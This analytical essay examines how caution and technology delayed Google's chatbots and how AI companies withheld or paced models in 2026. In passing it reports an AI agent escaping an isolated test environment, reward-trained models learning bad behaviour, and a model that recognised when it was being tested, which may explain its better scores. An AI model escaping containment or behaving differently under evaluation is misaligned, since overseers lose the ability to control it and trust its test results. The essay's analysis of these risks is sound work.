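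Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4% on the following Monday. Pichai called the episode "completely unacceptable" in a memo to staff (Kantrowitz, 2025, *How Google Pulled Off Its Stunning, Rapid-Fire AI Turnaround*). In the memo, he also promised better launch procedures and more testing by people trying to make products fail. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected the feature to return within a few weeks. It took six months, and at first only paying users could generate images of people. The delay suggests that Google was still willing to withhold a feature after a public failure, even when rivals offered something similar.

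### Rocks and glue in Search

On 14 May 2024, after a year of opt-in tests, Google began showing AI-written summaries in Search to everyone in the United States under the name AI Overviews. Within days people were sharing answers with advice to eat at least one small rock a day and to add glue to pizza sauce so the cheese would stick.

Unlike Bard's invented facts, these answers came from real web pages. The advice about rocks had started as a joke on a satirical website, and the suggestion to use glue came from an old forum comment. LaMDA's groundedness score might not have caught these errors.

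Elizabeth Reid, who had become head of Search, wrote at the end of May that Google had tested AI Overviews extensively but that nothing matched having millions of people use the feature. Google made more than a dozen changes, including showing less satire, relying less on forum posts for advice, and tightening the rules for health questions. Reid said that fewer than one in seven million searches with an AI Overview had produced an answer that broke Google's content policies. That figure covers harmful or obscene content, so it leaves out answers that were wrong but broke no policy.

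Google kept AI Overviews, and users cannot switch them off. In 2026 a New York Times analysis found that Google's AI answers were correct 90% of the time, a figure Google disputed as too low, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). Google had declined to release LaMDA partly because the chatbot made things up, but the company now puts AI answers at the top of the world's most visited website.

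### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

By 2025 Google had promised governments that it would publish information about the risks of its most capable models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for example, it committed to disclose their capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Companies usually publish this information in a model card, a short document released with the model.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. A spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". Fortune (2025) reported that it had still not appeared a week later. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company considered the model an experimental release. That label had been one reason Bard's reviewers made no recommendation for or against launch, and it was now a reason to delay publishing safety information about a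 model the public could already use.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the model family became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences". Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called the card meagre and warned that one full report per family could leave out specialised versions that behave differently from the original.

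Google published more that summer. In July, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers' reporting in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It rated Google's reporting on chemical and biological weapons as moderately detailed, behind Anthropic's and ahead of that of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had reported no such tests. Because the card was late, outsiders could not check Google's safety claims during the weeks when people were first using the model. Nobody has shown that the delay led to any harm, and there is no sign that Google lost customers over it.

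### The revised AI Principles

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives of its AI Principles with three headings on bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. It also dropped its list of technologies it would not pursue, such as weapons. Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead in AI. Critics saw this as Google abandoning the promise it made after the protest over Project Maven.

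The revision matters more for military work than for chatbots, which the old bans never clearly covered. Under the new text, the likely benefits should still substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and Google should use testing, monitoring and safeguards to reduce harm and avoid unfair bias. Google could have released Bard under either version. It had already released Bard when it revised the policy in February 2025, which suggests that the revision brought the written policy closer to a practice that had changed two years earlier.

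Google published the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework on the same day. This is a set of procedures for severe risks, such as a model giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. Google sets capability levels at which a model could become that dangerous without extra protection, tests whether its models have reached them, and plans safeguards, as Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains. The framework works alongside the Principles, according to Google DeepMind, and Google has revised it more often:

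| Date | Safety document | Model released |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 1.0 | |
| 4 February 2025 | Framework, version 2.0, and the revised AI Principles | |
| 25 March 2025 | | Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled experimental |
| 16 April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro model card | |
| 22 September 2025 | Framework, version 3.0 | |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro model card | Gemini 3 Pro |
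| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro model card | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 17 April 2026 | Framework, version 3.1 | |
| 18 November 2026 | | Gemini 4 Neon |

Google's reporting improved after the criticism of 2025. Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) in the same months it released the models. The Gemini 3 Pro card gives more information than earlier cards did, and Google also wrote a separate report assessing that model against the framework. In the report, Google DeepMind estimated how much harm someone could do by using the model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and called such estimates "highly uncertain" because there is so little data.

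### Four models in seven weeks

Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester that ranked it third among all models. Developers could use Neon through Google's programming interface from the first day, and paying subscribers could use it in the Gemini app, where it replaced a model called Argon (Constantin, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, 2026). Google had waited 15 months after first demonstrating LaMDA before letting even a small group of outsiders try it.

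At this pace, the timing of safety reports matters more. If a model card came 22 days late now, Google would probably have released another model by then, and some readers would learn about the risks of a model the app no longer offered.

Google does not release everything quickly. Pichai had said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June 2026, but Google had still not released it at the start of September, although it had released four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days, according to Fortune (2026). The delay was not necessarily due to caution, and a rival's executive took it as a sign that Google had fallen behind.

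Google showed clearer restraint in launching Neon itself. It was offering a version made for computer security first to "trusted defenders" in an access programme, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). AI Test Kitchen was also a limited release, but for a different reason. Google restricted LaMDA's conversations largely because the chatbot might say something false or offensive, whereas a model that is good at finding security flaws is risky because its answers may be correct.

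### Did the failures hurt Google's business?

Google's results show no lasting damage from the failures of 2023 and 2024. Search revenue rose 15% to $56.56 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and by that November Alphabet was worth close to $4 trillion for the first time, Fortune (2025) reported. In early 2026 Google's quarterly advertising revenue was up 16% at $77 billion. Alphabet's total revenue for the following quarter was nearly $120 billion, according to Lundy's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*. Google said in May 2026 that 900 million people regularly used Gemini, more than twice as many as a year earlier. OpenAI was now alarmed by Google's progress, and Sam Altman declared a "code red" there in December 2025 as Gemini gained ground, according to Fortune (2025).

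Google might have grown faster without the mistakes, and its results don't measure how many people trust it less. Its position in advertising also protected it. Kantrowitz quoted an advertising analyst who said Google had practically no competition, because OpenAI didn't sell ads at the time and marketers had nowhere else to take their budgets. A smaller company might have been hurt more by the same failures.

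The two sharp falls in Google's share price were brief, and the worst AI Overviews answers did not stop the company from making AI a permanent part of Search. Executives who feared for Google's reputation in 2021 could not have known this, but each recovery gave the company less reason to hold back the next product.

### Was caution abandoned, or did it move?

Google's critics say it gave up its caution once a competitor appeared. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google manager who runs the foundation behind the Signal messaging app, told Bloomberg that AI ethics had "taken a back seat". The events of early 2023 support the critics. Bard had the kind of faults Google had cited as reasons not to release Meena and LaMDA, and Google released it even though its reviewers said it wasn't ready. Google had also shortened its checks for reasons unrelated to any improvement in the technology.

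Google's defenders can argue that it moved its caution to a later stage. It launched Bard on a weak model with a waitlist, tested its search summaries on volunteers for a year, and suspended the generation of images of people for six months. Pichai told the Hard Fork podcast that Google could have brought some products to market earlier and was taking its time. The company has also written rules for severe risks, and it had no such rules when it was refusing to release LaMDA.

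The record after 2024 favours the defenders of faster releases more than the 2023 record does. Kantrowitz reported in November 2025 that Google had made fewer embarrassing mistakes that year, even though Reid had simplified the reviews in Search. "Lots of processes and lots of reviews just didn't happen anymore," an employee told him. Some of the old checks may have added delay without preventing much harm. But better models could also explain the improvement, since Google had put hundreds of Search engineers to work on them at DeepMind. Counting embarrassing headlines would also miss most ordinary errors.

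Both descriptions are partly right because they apply to different risks. For false, biased or offensive answers, Google has largely stopped withholding chatbots as a safeguard and now relies on tests, warnings and fixes. Users therefore encounter some faults before Google fixes them, and a fix can't help someone who has already followed bad advice about scuba diving. For severe risks such as biological weapons, Google has more formal procedures than it had in 2021, and an error there would be much harder to fix after release.

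Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly Google applies those procedures. The company publishes test results for models it releases, but it has not published a count of the models or features its reviewers stopped. The public record therefore does not show whether a recommendation like the one against Bard would have more effect today.

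## How much of the delay was due to caution and not to the technology?

The answer depends on the standard a chatbot had to meet before release. By the standard Google later applied to Bard, it held LaMDA back for perhaps seven to ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But LaMDA was not ready by the standard Google applied to Search, and in that case Google was not holding it back. Any hold delayed the public's access to such a chatbot only until ChatGPT came out. Google had also underinvested in large models, which delayed the technology.

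### Three possible intervals

Google has never said when its chatbot became acceptable, so the best substitutes are the dates when it made its progress public. The table shows the time from each of those dates to 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, because after that Google was preparing a launch rather than deciding whether to have one.

| Starting point | Time until ChatGPT | What must be true for all of it to be a release hold |
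|---|---|---|
| Google announces Meena, 28 January 2020 | 34 months | Meena was already fit for the public, with no fact-checking and no access to anything said more than seven turns earlier |
| Google first shows LaMDA, 18 May 2021 | 18 months | LaMDA was about as good in ordinary use as in two prepared recordings |
| Google publishes the LaMDA paper, January 2022 | 10 months | A public chatbot was acceptable even if known sources did not support a quarter of its factual replies |

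The 34-month figure is the hardest to defend for a general chatbot. When Google announced Meena, it had not yet begun to score factual accuracy, which Adiwardana and Luong listed among the qualities "worth considering in subsequent works". But they also suggested less demanding uses, such as practising a foreign language or voicing video game characters. A game character's factual errors would do little harm. Meena had also scored higher than XiaoIce, which already had millions of users, though Google's test probably understated XiaoIce's quality. Meena may have been nearly ready for such uses in 2020, if Google could keep it from being offensive.

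The 18-month figure relies on the recordings and on people's memories, since Google published no test results for the LaMDA of May 2021. Google's leaders and researchers may also have disagreed about when the delay began. A Search Engine Land commentary suggested that the leaders perhaps felt the technology "wasn't as ready" as the researchers thought.

There are at least scores to judge by for January 2022, but there was no agreed pass mark. The LaMDA researchers wrote that "more research is needed to develop robust standards for safety and fairness" in chatbots like theirs.

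If LaMDA was acceptable for release when Google first showed it, holding it back accounts for 18 months of the 34-month delay, or 53%. The share is 29% if LaMDA became acceptable in January 2022, and zero if it was still unacceptable when ChatGPT came out.

### An estimate from the speed of Bard

Google's response to ChatGPT gives a rough idea of how much work remained. The company gave its team 100 days to build a competitor, according to Quartz's summary of Wired's interviews with more than 50 current and former employees. Sissie Hsiao, who led the work, said Google wanted "quality over speed, but fast". Bard opened to the public 111 days after ChatGPT's release.

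If Google had begun the same hundred-day push at the end of January 2022, it would have finished on 11 May, the day it instead announced AI Test Kitchen. ChatGPT came out almost seven months later. By this estimate, caution held LaMDA back for about seven months if the model still needed the extra work, or ten if it was good enough when the paper appeared.

This estimate could be too long, because the Bard team could learn from ChatGPT and draw on staff from across the company. It could also be too short, because Google might have been able to start the push before January 2022. The estimate is also based on the standard Google applied to Bard, which was lower than its standard for LaMDA.

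### What Pichai says would have happened

Pichai has twice estimated when Google would have launched a chatbot if ChatGPT had not appeared. In 2025 he said "maybe a few months down the line", as NDTV reported. In April 2026 he said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that it would probably have been "nine months later or something like that".

If "a few" means three, Google would have launched around the end of February 2023. It opened Bard on 21 March, so ChatGPT would have made almost no difference to the date. Nine months would put the launch at the end of August, so ChatGPT would have brought it forward by about five months. Both estimates are casual, and Nemade thinks that without ChatGPT, Google would have kept holding the technology back.

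Google launched in less than four months, despite an estimate that a launch meeting its own standard was nine months away. It seems to have done this partly by working faster and partly by accepting a worse product, since it reassigned staff and also lowered its pass mark for fairness.

Pichai also denied that LaMDA was ready in May 2022. He told Cheeky Pint that Google had restricted AI Test Kitchen because it had no complete version of the chatbot trained with RLHF. He said the version he had seen was more toxic and "we couldn't have possibly put it out at that time". If he is right, Google was not holding LaMDA back out of caution before that date, and the evidence supports a delay of seven months at most.

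Pichai was in a position to know, but he was speaking four years later and defending his own decision. His description is also hard to reconcile with LaMDA's published safety score of 95.2%. He may have used an earlier version, or one without the safety filter.

### The company's delay and the public's

Google's hold kept the public waiting only until another developer released an acceptable chatbot. Let C be the date on which a developer could field an acceptable system, and H the length of its release hold. The public gets its first chatbot on the earliest of all the developers' release dates:

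first public release = min(C₁ + H₁, C₂ + H₂, …)

Here is an invented example with two developers:

| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable system (C) | January 2022 | November 2022 |
| Release hold (H) | 24 months | None |
| Release date (C + H) | January 2024 | November 2022 |

If Google had not held its chatbot back, the public would have had it in January 2022. Instead, people got OpenAI's that November, so Google's decision delayed public access to a chatbot by ten months, not 24.

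A rival's release also shortens Google's delay. Suppose Google reacts to OpenAI's launch by releasing its own chatbot four months later, in March 2023. Google then waits 14 months instead of the planned 24, and the public still waits ten months, until OpenAI's launch.

A third developer makes it harder to say who caused the wait. Suppose Anthropic had an acceptable chatbot in April 2022, around the time it trained the first Claude, and held it back for a year. The public would still have waited until November. If Anthropic had released its chatbot immediately, the wait would have been only three months. The other seven months would have occurred only because Google and Anthropic both held back.

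The formula also doesn't account for how the dates affected each other. OpenAI's system was ready sooner because Google had published the Transformer, and OpenAI hurried its launch partly because it feared a rival would launch first. Google therefore delayed public access to a chatbot less than it would have if it had kept its methods secret as well as withholding its product.

### Was the caution independent of the capability?

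Capability and caution are hard to separate as causes of the delay because false and toxic replies were both defects in the chatbots and the executives' reason for caution. Separating them requires deciding how many such replies are acceptable.

How much of the delay was due to caution depends on how accurate a chatbot must be before release. In January 2022, known sources supported 73.2% of LaMDA's factual replies. If 70% is enough, LaMDA was ready and caution explains the whole ten months before ChatGPT, but if the threshold is 90%, Google still needed that time to develop the technology. Dean described to Patel an ideal for search of a right answer every time. By that standard, Google could not have released Bard or any chatbot since.

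One way to test whether Google's caution had anything to do with the faults is to look at its language models that did not talk to users. Pichai told Cheeky Pint that Google immediately used the Transformer in Search, in BERT and MUM, models that help it interpret queries and web pages. He credited them with some of the biggest improvements in search quality of that period. If BERT misinterprets a query, the user sees a less useful list of links, whereas LaMDA could make a false statement in Google's name.

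Google was therefore willing to use language models, but it was more cautious where their mistakes would be more visible. Even in Search, it did not let them take over the whole ranking of results. Alba and Nylen reported that Pandu Nayak, its top search quality executive, testified that doing so would be "risky for Google — or for anyone else". This evidence does not establish the executives' motives, though, because BERT also strengthened the search business, while a chatbot might weaken it.

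Bard shows that part of Google's caution did not depend on what the technology could do, because Google changed its standard within weeks of ChatGPT's release, much faster than the technology could have improved. Telling people that Bard was not search made its errors easier to accept without making its replies more accurate.

Bard's poor reception shows that the defects were real. Bard got a fact wrong in its own advertisement, and employees who tested it complained that it gave dangerous advice. If Google had been holding back a finished product for two years, it should have had something better to release. The small model and the rushed launch explain some of Bard's faults, but LaMDA's test results had pointed to the same weakness with facts a year earlier.

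Raghavan's testimony allows for both caution and the technology as causes. "We were keeping it behind the covers, but were gradually developing it," he told the court. LaMDA's faults gave executives a reason to be cautious, but they decided separately how many faults to tolerate, and they changed that decision when a rival launched.

### Underinvestment as a third cause

Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, told students in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025) that Google had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He also said that the company had "messed up" by underinvesting after publishing the Transformer paper, and that it had not taken the technology seriously enough or necessarily spent enough on computing power to build larger models.

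Underinvestment differs from both a release hold and a technical obstacle. It makes C itself later, so a chatbot may be unready in 2022 because of a budget decision made several years earlier. Brin no longer had a daily role at Google when it refused to release the chatbot, so he may not have seen the refusals firsthand. But his remark is fairly believable because he was admitting a mistake by his own company.

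Pichai suggested one reason Google did not see the opportunity sooner. He said OpenAI's models may have improved more noticeably at writing code than at ordinary language, and that OpenAI was "lucky" to see this through GitHub, a service where programmers store and share their work. He thought there was perhaps "a signal we were missing".

Caution can also make C later. A company with no plans to launch a chatbot has little reason to finish the last stages of training it. DeepMind had used RLHF on Sparrow, so the method was available within Alphabet, but according to Pichai, LaMDA still had no complete version that used it. Earlier decisions not to release may have caused part of what he called unreadiness. If so, seven to ten months understates the effect of caution, but there is no good way to calculate by how much.

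### What an earlier release might have changed

Any account of what would have followed an earlier release is conjecture. If Google had opened LaMDA to the public in January 2022, it might have learned ten months sooner that people wanted help with letters and summaries. It could also have trained LaMDA on their requests and found some of the model's rarer faults.

An earlier release might also have brought investment sooner. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, according to Fortune (2023). If a popular Google chatbot had prompted similar investment a year earlier, the race between developers would probably have started sooner. Companies would then have been under pressure to shorten their tests when they had even less experience of what could go wrong.

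An earlier release might have changed very little. Meta's release of BlenderBot 3 did not make other companies rush out chatbots, and releasing LaMDA might not have either, because Google had not trained it to carry out requests the way ChatGPT could. People might have used it for fun for a few weeks, and the press might have reported its worst replies.

A failed launch could even have made the delay longer. Brin told the Stanford students that he tried to sell Google Glass, a computer worn as glasses, before it was cheap or polished enough. He said that once a product is public, expectations and expenses grow, and the company has to deliver by a certain time whether or not the work is finished. If LaMDA had failed publicly in 2021, Google's executives might have remembered it for years, as they remembered Tay.

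### Why one case cannot give a general rate

Even an exact figure for how long caution delayed Google's chatbots would not show how often companies hold back AI systems that are ready, or for how long. If developers held back only 5% of the systems they could release, those few would still attract the attention. LaMDA is well known partly because a rival succeeded with something similar. A withheld system that nobody else built would probably have remained obscure.

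Google's case also does not show how long the hold would have lasted if nothing had interrupted it. Statisticians call such a measurement "censored", as when a patient leaves a medical trial before it ends. In the invented example above, an outsider would record a hold of 14 months without knowing that Google had planned one of 24.

To estimate a general rate, researchers would need a list of systems chosen without regard to what became of them. It would have to include systems that incumbents and entrants released at once and ones they never released. For each system, the researchers would need to know what standard the developer set in advance, when the system met it, when the developer released the system and what prompted the release.

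None of the known cases has a public record of a standard set in advance and the date the system met it. Anthropic held back the first Claude, but rivals released chatbots before that hold ended. OpenAI spent most of the months before GPT-4's release testing and adjusting it, so it held the model back for little of that time. Sparrow has no release date, so the length of its delay can't be measured.

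## Are long release holds still likely?

Another hold of several years on an ordinary chatbot is unlikely, because rival companies are now only months behind one another and users are used to mistakes. Shorter holds have returned, but now over security risks. In April 2026 Anthropic kept a model from the public because people could use it to break into computer systems, and released a version with safeguards nine weeks later. Companies also use their unreleased models for research, so the technology can have large effects before the public gets access.

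### How long developers have waited

Developers seldom say when they finished training a model, so the time between training and release is known for only a few models. It was about a year for the first Claude and seven months for GPT-4, though both developers spent part of that time on safety work.

The best-documented case from 2026 is Anthropic's Mythos line of models. Amazon's cloud business began offering Claude Mythos Preview to a restricted group on 7 April, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, on 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The public waited 63 days for a model of this class, plus however long Anthropic had used Mythos Preview privately before April.

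Anthropic has since published figures showing how far its private models are ahead of its public ones. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists the scores from Anthropic's charts. The capability index in this table combines many tests, and higher is better. Loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better.

| Anthropic model | Date in 2026 | Released by 4 December? | Loss | Capability index |
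|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | Yes | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | Yes | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | No | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Yes | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | No | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn | Yes | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | No | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The internal model from September scored higher than Fable 5.2, which was still Anthropic's strongest public model when the company published the figures on 4 December. On this index, Anthropic's private models were at least two months ahead of its public ones. The gap isn't necessarily a hold, since an internal model may still need safety training, and Anthropic may never have meant to sell some of these versions. But if the company releases the September model, the wait will have been longer than the nine weeks for Fable 5.

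### Why long holds have become harder

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that US developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the closest rival is three months behind and releases its model at once, a company that holds its own back for three years delays public access to such a model by only three months, and loses customers for the rest of that time.

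Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so shareholders can now sell if they think it is falling behind. They can do so quickly, as Alphabet's fall in value after its unconvincing AI event in 2023 showed. Still, being a public company does not rule out restraint. Less than two weeks after its listing, Anthropic announced that it had delayed work on its next model.

Unreliability is also now a weaker reason to delay a release, because users tolerate AI answers that are sometimes wrong. A developer with a chatbot as unreliable as LaMDA could label it experimental and release it. The developer's main worry would be that nobody would use it when better ones were available.

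### The models withheld in 2026

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. It gave a group of technology companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic described the model in a 244-page model card and announced no plans to sell it generally. The company had never before published a model card without offering the model commercially.

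Participants paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic could therefore earn something from Mythos Preview while withholding it from the general public, which made its hold easier to afford than Google's. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises its abilities, and Amodei has acknowledged that some people accuse Anthropic of hype. But the company gave up two months of sales to the general public, and a firm that only wanted publicity could have made the same claims with a shorter delay.

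When Anthropic released Fable 5, it added safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. At the same time, it released Mythos 5 without some of those safeguards to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers. This gave the public most of the model's abilities while keeping the most dangerous ones restricted. Axios pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. If the safeguards were insufficient in April, much of the wait was development time rather than a release hold in the strict sense.

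Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index. A company may use a limited preview to test a product or manage demand, so Carbon is weaker evidence of caution than Mythos.

Some of that autumn's mathematical results also came from models that the public could not use. Anthropic wrote in October, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, that an internal Claude model had found the core of a new algorithm without human input. The algorithm disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems. An internal Anthropic model also produced the proof behind a paper by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams that refuted two similar conjectures. Other researchers could read and build on these results at once without access to the models.

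### How the new reasons differ from Google's

The danger with Mythos Preview, as with the security version of Gemini 4 Neon, was that people could use its good answers to do harm. Google could warn users that Bard made things up, and those who read the warning could check its answers. But a warning doesn't protect a hospital whose computers someone attacks with a chatbot's help, because the hospital never agreed to take that risk.

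The time gained from a hold is also more useful. Google learned little by keeping LaMDA away from outsiders, but Project Glasswing's participants could repair flaws while attackers had no access to the model. As a made-up example, suppose they fix 10% of the remaining flaws each week. After nine weeks, the share left is

0.9⁹ ≈ 39%

and after eighteen weeks it is 15%. The first nine weeks remove 61% of the flaws and the next nine only 24%. Meanwhile, rivals get closer to releasing a model with the same abilities. So even a developer that cared only about security would have less and less reason to keep waiting, unless it expected its rivals to wait as well.

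Progress also affects the two kinds of risk differently. A better chatbot makes fewer factual mistakes, so Google's reason for caution should have weakened as its models improved. But a model that is better at programming is usually better at finding security flaws too. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's skill in security to its general ability to understand and change complex software. This reason for restricting a model will therefore probably recur, and safeguards that are adequate for one model may not be enough for the next.

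### What companies do with unreleased models

Meena and LaMDA could do little of Google's research, but internal models are now useful to the people building their successors. The strongest of Anthropic's three internal models is also the strongest its staff are using, according to figures from Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, reported by 凤凰网. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November 2026, which predicted the company's own code better than GPT-6.2 Astra, its best public model, with a loss of 0.732 against 0.761.

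A hold on such a model slows the public down but not necessarily the company. Suppose an internal model makes researchers 50% faster, and the company keeps it private for six months. In that time they do

6 × 1.5 = 9 months' work

at their old speed. The company's next model then arrives sooner, and the gap between what it has and what the public can use may grow. The 50% is invented, and the real effect depends on how much of the work a model can do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that it can yet do the most open-ended part. They had AI agents attempt research of that kind, and expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. They see a growing gap between tasks like proofs and code, where a computer can check the answer, and tasks where it can't.

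Amodei has proposed a hold on internal use. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better models without human guidance. At the hypothetical speed-up above, the company would lose about a week of extra progress each time. That is a modest loss, but two weeks is also a short time to find out whether a new model is dangerous.

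The company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted more time to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to copy it, and to improve its alignment, which is how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay. OpenAI, by contrast, paused work on its strongest models in September in response to an incident. An AI agent had escaped from an isolated test environment, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

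Neither pause was a release hold, because the companies stopped before they had a finished system to withhold. A pause in training can therefore slow the technology itself. It is also hard to detect from outside, since customers see only that the next model comes later.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

A company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded by asking for rules that would bind everyone. In June 2026, a week after a similar statement by Anthropic, OpenAI called for an international body that could coordinate a slowdown if necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

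OpenAI made a more specific suggestion in November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Constantin noted that the post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that broke it.

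They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which Google's researchers had used to improve Meena. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two rise and fall together. Eight days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He also published OpenAI's scores there, despite a concern that they would show competitors how far the company had got.

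Perplexity summarizes a broad range of abilities in one number, and a developer can calculate it as soon as the first stage of training ends. Unlike a rule about public release, a limit based on perplexity would therefore apply to models that a company used only internally. It might also give some warning of abilities that nobody had yet thought to test.

A limit on computing power would be easier for outsiders to understand, but it may no longer single out the most capable models. California's and New York's AI safety laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, about 280 times what Google used to train LaMDA. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations to train, 凤凰网 reported, citing Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. Better methods had allowed Anthropic to improve its models without such large training runs.

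### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing the losses of Anthropic's own models and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss leaves out everything a model learns in the later stage of reinforcement learning, when developers train it to solve problems and carry out tasks. These figures for older OpenAI models show how much that can matter:

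| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. Facebook's researchers ran into a milder form of this problem in 2020, when the model with the lowest perplexity was not the one people most liked talking to.

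Developers could also easily make a model's loss look worse, for instance by changing how the first stage of training ends. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so a company could stay under a limit this way without harming its product. To look worse on an index of practical abilities, the company would have to sell a weaker model or lie about its results.

Kaplan's remaining objection was that limiting the first stage would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. This method trains a model to earn rewards, and the model can learn bad behaviour if a reward is badly designed. Anthropic tested four models that went through later training together. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour, and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67, where lower is better. This would suggest a stronger first stage makes a model easier to align. Kaplan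 called the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising when it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, had already raised some of these objections. He pointed out that the measure ignores later training and that scores vary with the text and methods a developer uses, so Anthropic's losses of about 0.25 cannot be compared with OpenAI's of about 0.9. He still thought the measure useful for following one company's progress, and complained that Anthropic had not named an alternative. Kaplan now proposed keeping loss as an early warning and adding other measures, such as an index of practical abilities and a measure of how much AI was speeding up AI research.

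Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit on perplexity could slow progress. Among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved over time, at about 52% of the speed of the best such models. If the same held for the leading companies, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It may not hold for them, because companies that could improve their models only through later training would put more effort into it.

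Critics who want a longer slowdown think these proposals are too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic was asking for restraint while racing towards superintelligence itself. Both companies would benefit from rules that slowed their rivals, but they have also published figures that competitors can use. They have agreed to give outside evaluators employee-like access, which could let these evaluators test a model before its release.

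### Slow adoption is a different kind of delay

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, but they expect the pace at which AI changes society to depend more on people and organisations than on the models' abilities. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, likewise argued that adoption can lag decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

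In these cases the developer has released its model, and the delay comes from hospitals, regulators or other users. Kapoor and colleagues want to shorten some of these delays, for instance by reforming how drugs are tested. Changing a developer's release policy would not shorten them.

The difference matters for forecasts. As before, C is the date on which a developer has an acceptable system and H is its release hold. Let A be the time that users need to adopt the system, and W the time the developer waits before using it internally. Then

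effects through public use begin at C + H + A

effects through the developer's own research begin at C + W

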